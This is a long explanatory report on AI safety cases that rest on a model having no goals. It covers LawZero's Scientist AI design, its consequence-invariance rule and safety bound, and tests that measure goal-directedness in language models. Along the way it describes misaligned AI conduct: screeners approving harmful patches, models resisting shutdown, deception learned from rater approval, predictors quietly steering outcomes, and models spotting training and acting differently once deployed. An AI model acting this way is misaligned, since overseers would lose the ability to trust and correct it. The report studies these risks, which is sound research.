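# Measuring how agentic an AI model is when its safety case depends on passivity

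## What a safety case based on passivity claims

A passive AI system answers questions or makes predictions but pursues no goals of its own. Passive systems appeal to researchers who worry about losing control of powerful AI, because a system without goals has no reason to deceive its operators, gather resources or avoid being shut down. The opposite of passivity is agency, the degree to which a system steers events towards outcomes. Some developers would like to argue that a system is safe to use because it has low agency. To do that, they need a way to show that a capable model has little agency and to notice if that changes.

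Such a reason is usually presented as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. A claim states something about the system, such as that it will not leak patient records. The evidence comes from tests, inspections or proofs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and people tend to leave it out. Feakins and colleagues object to one published AI safety case that bases its claim of "no new cyberattack risk" directly on test results, with no reasoning to connect them. More detailed cases also list defeaters, which are facts that would undo a claim if true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety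 Decisions* (2026) includes defeaters in a worked case for a coding agent.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments AI developers can make into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber could not steal the diamond under any circumstances, for example because he is an infant who cannot walk yet. A control argument is that he could steal it if he were free, but he is in jail. A trustworthiness argument is that he could steal it but won't, because he is firmly committed to obeying the law. A deference argument is that a credible security manager says the diamond is safe, and in the AI case this manager is itself an AI adviser.

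A safety case based on passivity is a type of trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues list six properties that such an argument might establish, including truthfulness, obedience to the developer's rules, and "non-agency". They reason that causing a catastrophe may take creative planning towards a dangerous goal, so a developer could argue that a system without goal-directed tendencies will not cause one. Whichever property the developer picks, the system's behaviour must fit it even under determined attempts to break it, and must continue to fit it for the whole period of use. The second requirement is the hard one, because real use brings rare inputs and conditions that no test covered. Clymer and colleagues thought that cautious trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems would probably need fundamental research advances.

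### A screening model as an example

A safety case based on passivity depends on the premise that the model does not pursue goals of its own. Suppose a company runs a coding agent on its servers and does not fully trust it. The agent submits a software patch for deployment, an example that *AI Safety* (2026) also uses. A second model, the screener, reads a description of the patch and returns the probability that the patch will do harm. Ordinary software then compares that probability with a threshold and either allows or blocks the patch. The company might argue as follows.

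1. No action of the agent takes effect unless the screener puts its probability of harm below the threshold.
2. The screener knows enough about software to recognise the harmful actions that the agent could propose.
3. The screener does not pursue goals of its own, so nothing pulls its answers away from its best estimate.
4. The screener has no tools, no memory from one query to the next, and no way to act except by returning a number.
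5. All of this will stay true for as long as the company uses the system.
6. The agent is therefore unlikely to do serious harm to the servers.

Without the claim about goals, the conclusion does not follow. A screener that understands software and favours some outcomes over others could approve a harmful patch because it foresees what the patch would do, even if the screener can output only a single number. Clymer and colleagues make the same point about what they call watchdog models. A developer can assume the worst about the agent being watched, but needs a trustworthiness argument to show that the watchdog is reliable.

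Most of the other premises are easier to check than the claim about goals. Engineers can read the code that blocks patches, list the screener's permissions and test it on patches they know are harmful. These checks don't show whether the screener has a goal. It could miss a harmful patch out of ignorance or because of a goal, and a screener with a goal might still give the right answer nearly every time.

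A safety case based on passivity addresses only part of the risk, even if the model is passive. The screener in the example could have no goals and still miss a subtle bug. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar screener as one use of Scientist AI, a predictor whose training should leave it without goals. The paper's safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

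### Three components of agency

The claim that a system "has no goals" is too coarse to test. LawZero, the research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides agency into three components, which *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains for general readers. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means favouring some outcomes over others and acting accordingly, as a chess engine does when it plays to win. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which lets an experienced mechanic recognise a worn bearing by its sound.

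Each component comes in degrees. Fornasiere and colleagues define a system as goal-directed to the extent that it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. An image classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but it has a small one if its designer arbitrarily gives one class double weight.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, so removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk of losing control. It compares a system without affordances to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. The design it proposes, which the screener also follows, keeps intelligence high, aims to eliminate goal-directedness and narrows affordances as a second line of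 defence.

If intelligence counts as part of agency, though, a system becomes more agentic by definition as it becomes more intelligent. This is awkward because the appeal of a passive system is that it might be very intelligent and still harmless. When checking a safety case, it is clearer to treat capability as a separate quantity and assess the other two components of agency.

The separation has some experimental support. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models from early 2025 a set of toy blocks and a noisy measuring tool. Most of the models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task. They did much worse when the estimate was one step in building a tower, often because they stopped measuring too soon. They had the ability but did not fully apply it to the goal. Conversely, *A Behavioural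 and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that when a model consistently fails at a task because it lacks the skill, an observer could mistake the failure for the absence of a goal.

Autonomy is distinct from agency in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to run without its user's involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unattended in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also treats the two as independent scales, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) makes autonomy one of four ingredients of agency, alongside efficacy, goal complexity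 and generality. The distinction matters for a passivity-based case because a company cannot establish that its model lacks goals by pointing out that a human approves every step. A model with goals could shape what it submits for approval.

Agency is also different from misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. An agent that works hard at exactly what its user wants is highly agentic but not misaligned. Under the passivity premise, the model has no goals, good or bad, so the developer doesn't have to show that its goals are good. Implicit agency threatens this premise. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use the term for goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They suspect that it comes from imitating text written by people with purposes,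 and from training that rewards outputs for their effects on the people who judge them.

### Capability and propensity

The passivity premise is a claim about a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody pushes it to act. Most of the established methods for testing AI measure capability, which is what a model can do when someone does push it.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, show why the methods do not simply carry over. Psychometricians commonly model the chance of success on a test item as

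P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the item, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Propensities do not work like that, because a test-taker can have too much of one as well as too little. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

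P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and A scales the peak to 1. The resulting curve is hill-shaped. If too little of a propensity is never a problem, the lower limit is not needed and the curve only falls. A passivity-based case has this one-sided shape because the safety concern is too much pursuit of goals.

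The study tested the method on six model families, using easy questions so that lack of skill would not hide the tendency. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The four propensities were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a tendency to make claims about things the model does not know. The study did not measure goal pursuit, so it shows that propensities can be measured carefully, but not that anyone has yet measured this one.

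The two kinds of test also support different conclusions. One success proves that a model can do something, but a hundred trials without the behavior don't prove that it never will, and they are even weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. Propensities also change easily and depend partly on the model's instructions. To place a model on the scale, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends deliberately shifting it with system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question.

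### Model and scaffold

A scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to keep acting, makes the same difficulty worse. Fornasiere and colleagues regard a language model that has only learned the statistics of human text as not goal-directed. But if its prompt contains a goal, the model will continue as a person with that goal would, which in a loop amounts to pursuing it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues concede that their own Scientist AI could be used this way. A user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out each answer, and feed the results back in.

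The scaffold can change safety-relevant behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a model running as an agent often complies with harmful requests that it would be more likely to refuse as a chatbot. Tests of the screener without a scaffold would therefore not show how it behaves once someone gives it a memory and a browser.

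This has become pressing because leading models now often run inside such scaffolds. By late 2026 they routinely work as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the trend by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its original chart showed that length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting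 harder to measure".

METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. But weak judgement isn't evidence of passivity. When models could only answer one question at a time, that restriction kept them passive whatever their tendencies were. A company that picks a screener from today's leading models is picking a model that other customers use to pursue goals for hours.

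### Four signs and four views

Researchers can look for agency in four kinds of behaviour. Goal persistence means continuing to pursue a goal over time and despite obstacles or competing pressures. In one test by Everitt and colleagues, a half-built tower collapses and the model can rebuild it or give up. Interruption resistance means acting to prevent or delay being stopped, paused or changed. Initiative means starting actions or plans that nobody asked for. Sensitivity to scaffolding means how much any of this behaviour appears or grows when the same model gets tools, memory and a loop.

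People disagree about what such signs could establish. LawZero's researchers hold that the right training can produce a highly capable model with no goals of its own. Others expect every useful model to have some agency, and would measure it and keep it below a cap. Still others attribute agency to the whole system of model, scaffold and permissions, and so hold that no test of the model alone can show that a deployment is passive. Those who doubt the whole approach would drop the premise about goals and base the safety case on inability, meaning what the system could not do even if it tried.

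## The view that a model can be trained to have no goals

Scientist AI is LawZero's design for a highly capable model with no goals of its own. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the ideal to the law of gravity, which pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree.

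The idea grew out of earlier proposals for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might control and use one. Restricting a system to answering questions limits the actions available to it, but an oracle with goals could still choose answers that manipulate its readers. LawZero wants to build a system that also has no goals.

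The argument for this view has developed over three papers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed the design in February 2025, Fornasiere and colleagues explained it for general readers in March 2026, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues added a mathematical safety argument in June 2026. If the argument works, a company could support the claim that its screener has no goals by showing how the developer trained it, instead of relying on behavioural tests.

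### Where unwanted goals might come from

When a programmer runs a language model in a loop until a task is done, the goal is in the code, where anyone can read it. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls this explicit agency. Implicit agency is hidden in the trained network.

LawZero traces implicit agency to the two stages of training used for today's leading models. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate human text by predicting the next word, and imitating text well includes imitating how writers pursue their goals. Most people want to stay alive, for example, which might explain why some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training models on text about undesirable behaviour made them more likely to behave that way.

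The later stage uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio points out that this can teach a model goals that nobody wrote down. If human raters reward answers they like, the model learns to win their approval, and flattery or deception may win it more reliably than the truth. Self-preservation can also arise without anyone rewarding it, because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. LawZero cites a 2024 paper by Margaret Li and colleagues that describes a trade-off in which reinforcement learning makes a model more like a single coherent agent but less faithful to the full range of human text.

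This account of the causes is plausible but unproven. LawZero acknowledges that most studies have found signs of implicit agency without tracing them to a model's architecture, training or data, and Bengio presents his explanations as hypotheses. LawZero still concludes that developers cannot reliably suppress such drives once a model has them, and should train a system that never acquires them.

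### Learning from text without imitating it

The design begins by rewriting every training record so that it is clearly either a fact or a "communication act", a step LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote it. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn more about the people who make them without having to treat the claims as true. The sentence "my goal is to destroy the world" becomes something that a person once wrote, which the predictor should explain rather than continue.

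The predictor then learns to estimate what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement once all the evidence has changed an initial probability, or prior. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working, and a journal then reports that it works. Going by its record, the journal publishes such a report for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. The probability that the drug works is now

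(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

The predictor should answer 43%. A model that took the report as fact would assign a probability of 100% to the drug working, and a model that imitated journals would learn to write more reports like it.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for everything people have written, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require a training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) that reaches zero only if every answer equals the posterior. They also add a second model, the Explainer, that suggests unstated facts that might account for a record. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, the Explainer must suggest that X is true, and the predictor must assign a probability to that suggestion. The predictor is therefore trained to judge X itself, even in fields where the dataset contains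 few established facts.

Scientist AI's training starts from a random network, which has no goals. An existing language model would need less training, but it has already learned from text without context and may have absorbed goals. The trained model should have no goals either. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a case in which two theories fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would want to run an experiment to decide between them, whereas Scientist AI would average over both without trying to find out which is right.

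### Training that ignores consequences

A network that starts without goals could still acquire some as training moves it toward the posterior. LawZero's main protection is consequence-invariance, the rule that no part of training may depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by forecasting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A forecaster has a reason to steer events if he can influence them and his reward depends on how they turn out.

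LawZero's rule excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and also subtler kinds of feedback. Suppose a developer deploys ten versions of a predictor and keeps the one whose forecasts turn out best. The developer could end up keeping a version that influences events to match its forecasts. Under the rule, the developer must choose between versions using only the fixed dataset. The developer can add records of what happens after deployment to the dataset for a later training run, where they are treated like any other records. The rule also allows the predictor to learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, provided that training never rewards it for causing them.

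An auditor could check much of this argument by reading the training code, which makes it attractive as evidence for a safety case. But a company that buys one of today's leading models as a screener can't use the argument, because their developers train them with reinforcement learning.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Imagine relabelling the possible futures in a way that leaves the past alone and swaps only futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Call the relabelling σ, and write Q(y | x) for the probability that the predictor gives to y if x holds. The predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

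Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

If the prior gives no grounds for telling two futures apart, the predictor must treat them alike. The posterior has this property, but so does a useless predictor that answers 50% to everything, because the property concerns neutrality and not accuracy.

### A worked example: steering a random walk

The paper's main example shows how a perfectly accurate forecaster could still steer events. A marker at position z on a number line moves one step left or right at each tick. Before each step, the forecaster publishes the probability that the marker will move right, and publishing it affects the marker. Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability of a move to the right.

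Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another. A predictor that favoured position +3 could publish 3/4 whenever the marker was left of +3 and 1/4 whenever it was right of it. The marker would drift to +3 and stay near it, and nobody who checked the forecasts would find an error.

To see what consequence-invariance forbids, let b(z) be the forecast at position z minus 1/2, so that a positive b pulls the marker to the right. Nothing in this small world distinguishes left from right in advance, so swapping them is a permitted relabelling. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

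b(−z) = −b(z),

which also forces b(0) to be 0. The table gives the values of b for a predictor that steers towards +3 and one that steers towards 0.

| Position z | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b(z), steering towards +3 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| b(z), steering towards 0 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

Steering towards +3 breaks the rule. The values at −1 and 1 should have opposite signs, but both are +1/4, and the value at 0 should be 0. Steering towards 0 satisfies the rule everywhere, because 0 is its own mirror image. A predictor could also satisfy it by pulling the marker to +3 on the right half of the line and to −3 on the left half.

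How much the rule forbids depends on how many symmetries the situation has. In a variant of the example, the positions form a circle and the marker starts at a random one. Rotations are then permitted relabellings too, so the predictor cannot steer towards any particular position. In the real world, it's hard to say what the equally likely mirror image of "the operators lose the ability to shut the system down" would be. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the dependence on symmetries a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

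They also concede that the mathematical requirement is hard to test or certify from a system's outputs alone. To expose a violation, a tester has to find a symmetry that moves the event in question. Because any half-trained predictor makes asymmetric errors, they impose the requirement on the training process rather than on the finished predictor. A developer could therefore meet the requirement exactly and still produce a predictor that breaks the symmetry. The paper's safety bound is meant to show that such a predictor is unlikely to be dangerous.

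### The guardrail and the safety bound

A predictor without preferences would answer a question about making poison as readily as one about rain, so LawZero puts a guardrail in the scaffold to filter its answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor's answer is 55%. Before releasing that number, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of harm if the user gets the answer and if the user gets nothing. The chance of harm from releasing the answer is 30%, which is far too high, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". The guardrail depends on consequences, but people choose which harms count and how much risk to accept, and they can inspect both choices.

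The guardrail works only as well as the predictor estimates harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise the probability of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with withholding every answer. They want to bound the probability that training produces such a predictor.

To do this they sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Two quantities then matter:

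- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are random, before any training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof takes three lines, where the sums run over the bands:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | band) × P(band)

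≤ Σ C_bad × R_shell × P(band)

= C_bad × R_shell.

The top line splits the probability by band. The inequality holds because no band starts with a dangerous fraction above R_shell and training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad. The last step follows because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If at most 3 random predictors in a million are dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 10, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 3 in 100,000. If training could multiply it by a million, the bound would be 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

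The mathematics is therefore simple once a reader accepts the limit on what training can do, as the paper acknowledges. The dispute is over whether the two quantities are small.

### Are the two quantities small?

For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues imagine a guardrail that watches over a mental-health chatbot. To harm many initially healthy users severely, the chatbot would have to make each of them more vulnerable over a long series of replies, and the guardrail would have to pass every one. Take 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1 in 100 predictors in a band makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes them all is

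(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

That number is tiny almost entirely because it assumes the errors are independent. If a single false belief, such as that flattery cannot hurt vulnerable people, produced all 10,000 errors, and 1 in 100 predictors held that belief, then 1 in 100 would be dangerous. The authors describe the number as illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence, but without that assumption the theorem gives no value for R_shell.

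A more detailed version of the bound, in an appendix, shows where shared causes would enter. For a single band it reads

P(dangerous | band) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

Here N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm, and K₀ measures how much random initialisation favours dangerous predictors. K measures how much the information available to training reveals which predictors are dangerous. The product dΨ measures how rare the dangerous patterns are, and d is roughly the number of questions that the predictor can answer. Since d is astronomically large, the authors expect dΨ to far outweigh the other terms. They warn that this could fail if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, where changes to the predictor barely affect its loss. An example would be a single false belief that has wide effects on harm but little effect on overall accuracy.

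The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. Training contains no signal that marks a predictor as dangerous or rewards it for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to be linked to something that does affect training. LawZero's researchers think a strong link is unlikely, but they have not proved that none exists.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose tests that could prove them wrong. Researchers would train many predictors from independent random starts, note which loss bands training passes through, and search those bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that finding none would not confirm it. If 10,000 random draws from a band contained no dangerous predictor, the true fraction could still plausibly be 3 in 10,000, which is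 far too high for a catastrophic harm. For C_bad, researchers could check whether gradients or other quantities that guide training predict which predictors are dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also accept that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice.

Readers who doubt the claim about C_bad can rely on a weaker result. With enough training, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result doesn't cover partly trained predictors, which include any that a company could deploy. Both results assume that the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment. A developer would have to show this separately, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much.

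### Objections

Training might produce a network containing a goal-seeking process, which researchers call an inner optimizer, even if nobody rewarded goal-seeking. LawZero replies that an inner optimizer with a harmful goal would have to answer safety questions falsely, which would raise its loss. This requires safety questions to carry substantial weight in training, as the design specifies, because 10,000 false answers among trillions would hardly change the average. But an inner optimizer is also the clearest example of a single cause producing many coordinated errors, so the multiplication in the chatbot example gives no reassurance here. The reply therefore depends on training not favouring such networks by accident.

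Self-fulfilling predictions raise a different difficulty. One critic of the 2025 proposal argued that a predictor which ignores the effects of its own answers will be less accurate, since people ask for predictions in order to act on them. The later papers answer this by training the predictor on hypothetical questions, such as how likely a bank is to fail if the published forecast is 5%. A published forecast q should then satisfy

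q = the probability of the event if the forecast is q.

More than one forecast may come true if published. If publishing a 5% chance of a bank run keeps customers calm and publishing 90% starts the run, both forecasts could be correct, and the choice between them helps determine whether the bank survives. LawZero leaves that choice to the scaffold, under written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies oracles that return a set of answers, also places the problem in this design's scaffold rather than its predictor. This approach depends on accurate answers to the hypothetical questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem.

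A predictor might also have knowledge that its answers do not reflect. The paper suggests that the Explainer helps, because training penalises the predictor when its answers are inconsistent with the probabilities it gives to the Explainer's statements. If the predictor "knew" that a patch would open a back door, questions about the patch should reveal this. The paper acknowledges that the approach reaches only knowledge that a model can put into words. Its safety bound doesn't require a full solution, because it counts harmful patterns of answers regardless of what happens inside the network.

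Another group of critics thinks LawZero draws the line between agents and non-agents too sharply. For example, the same network that rates chess moves is a classifier if someone uses its output as ratings and a chess player if someone plays its top-rated move. Defenders of the design reply that agency depends on how training selected the outputs. An agent's outputs are dangerous because training selected them for their effects, so the agent will adapt them to however people plan to respond, whereas a predictor's outputs should depend only on what is true. On this account, agency increases as training rewards outcomes more directly, over longer periods and with tighter feedback from the world.

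This is a good reply, but it makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, as Fornasiere and colleagues themselves describe it. A safety case then has to specify how little goal-directedness is acceptable, and the design provides no way to measure that. Critics also worry that if a predictor needs much more computing power than an agent to reach the same ability, the extra training could bring back some of the agency that the method removed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that contextualized data keeps all the information in ordinary text, so the predictor should lose no ability in principle, but they have not tested this.

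Some objections concern the assumptions behind the mathematics. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines a bound on harm that Bengio and others published in 2025, which assumed that the true explanation of the world is among those the oracle considers. The 2026 argument makes a similar assumption and defends it on the grounds that its explanations can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should cover every known scientific theory. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is more pessimistic about the whole programme and predicts that the design will run into the same alignment failures as agents do.

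LawZero also limits its argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) to one risk, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The paper excludes misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of the predictor, and training data chosen so that even an honest posterior leads to harm. The exclusion of agents may matter most in practice. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he believed the predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and LawZero is working on this. The published theorem does not cover such an agent, and training the predictor on the results of its own actions would break the rule on which the theorem depends.

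### Experiments on parts of the design

Since July 2026, several experiments have tested ideas that Scientist AI depends on, using ordinary language models rather than the predictor itself. *Epistemic Goggles* (2026), which bears on contextualization, taught models invented claims together with information about where the claims came from. In one case, every test question brought up the claim, and the model mentioned its origin in 79% of the answers in which it resisted the claim. In another, with a mixed set of questions, the figure was 10%. On neutral questions, the models never mentioned the origin. They seem to have learned the origin as a fact to use when it was relevant, which is how LawZero hopes its predictor will treat "S claimed X". These results don't show whether this also stops a model from absorbing the goals of the people it reads about.

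Some evidence also suggests that training can give a network usable Bayesian beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports on models that recommended flights after a few observations. One model was trained on the answers of an ideal Bayesian calculation, and another on the correct answers. The model with the Bayesian training came closer to ideal reasoning. Its middle layers contained quantities from Bayes' rule, and its recommendations partly depended on them. However, flight recommendation is a small problem for which the researchers could calculate the ideal answers, and nobody can do that for most questions that people would put to Scientist AI.

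*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether current models already have the kind of consistency that LawZero wants to train. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a news source being careful, and assigns a claim a 90% probability of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. To be consistent, it should give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. Potash asked seven models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations, then compared each model's direct answer about the claim with the one calculated from its other answers. The average gap was less than 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that remained when Potash reworded the questions. In all seven models, larger gaps tended to go with less accurate answers.

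This partly helps LawZero by suggesting a way to spot unreliable probabilities without knowing the right answer. It also means consistency is poor evidence of passivity. The two most consistent models had no training of the kind LawZero proposes, and their developers built them to work as assistants and agents. So a screener that passed Potash's test could still have goals.

One of LawZero's own experiments suggests another reason the design may be hard to verify. Its researchers disturbed language models' internal activity while the models processed a chosen sentence, either by switching off some of the activity, a method known as dropout, or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers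 have used dropout during training, and they sometimes add noise when a model is in use. The researchers therefore raise the possibility that a model could tell from its own internal activity whether it is in training. A predictor that could do this might fit the posterior closely throughout training and answer differently once a company relied on it.

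## The view that agency can be measured in a model and capped

Scientist AI requires a new kind of model, and even its designers treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A company choosing a screener from models already on sale might settle for the weaker claim that the model has some agency, but less than an agreed limit. The premise about goals would then rest on a measurement, which an auditor could repeat whenever the developer released a new version.

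The measurement would have to distinguish a lack of drive from a lack of skill, because a cap that only weak models can meet would rule out any useful screener. It would also have to detect goals that nobody assigned, since the premise is about the model's own goals. Researchers have made more progress on separating drive from skill than on finding unassigned goals.

### How much of its ability a model uses

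Everitt and colleagues, who ran the block-building tests, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

GD = (E[R_actual] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random]).

R is the score on a task, and E[·] is its average over many attempts. R_actual is the model's score, and R_random is the score an agent would get by acting at random. R_full is the best score an agent with the model's abilities could get. A model that uses its abilities fully has a GD of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a GD of 0. A value above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

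Nobody can observe R_full directly, so Everitt and colleagues infer it from subtasks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings have a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to state the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. A simulation then adds errors drawn from these recorded errors to the true heights and stacks the two blocks that look tallest. The average over 10,000 simulated towers estimates what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully during the tower task as it does in the separate test.

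A weak model can score higher than a strong one on this measure. Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm tall, so the possible two-block towers are 18, 16 and 14 cm tall and a random builder averages 16 cm. The strong model measures the blocks well when that is its only task, but rushes the measuring when it also has to build a tower. The weak model measures them badly in both cases.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
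|---|---|---|
| Random tower | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Tower with full use of its ability | 18.0 cm | 16.8 cm |
| Tower it actually builds | 17.0 cm | 16.6 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50 | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |

The strong model builds the taller tower but gets the lower score. Something similar happened in the experiments, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was their only task. When they also had to plan the arrangement, they did no better than the other models, which lowered their scores.

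A measure of drive should do this, but it makes a cap harder to set. A limit of 0.6 would admit the strong model in the example, at 0.50, and exclude the weak one, at 0.75, even though the strong model has more effect on its surroundings. A developer would therefore have to set the limit for a given level of capability and lower it as capability grows.

### What the block tests found

Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks. The first was the two-block tower. In the second, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to work out how to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted with a passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined everything and hid the heights again. Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the tasks in March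 and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but even they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Rushed measuring was often the cause. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 cm for a block that could not have been taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but it built the towers without doing so and got them wrong.

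Models can also perform worse in long conversations, which might have explained the results. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task, so length was not the main cause.

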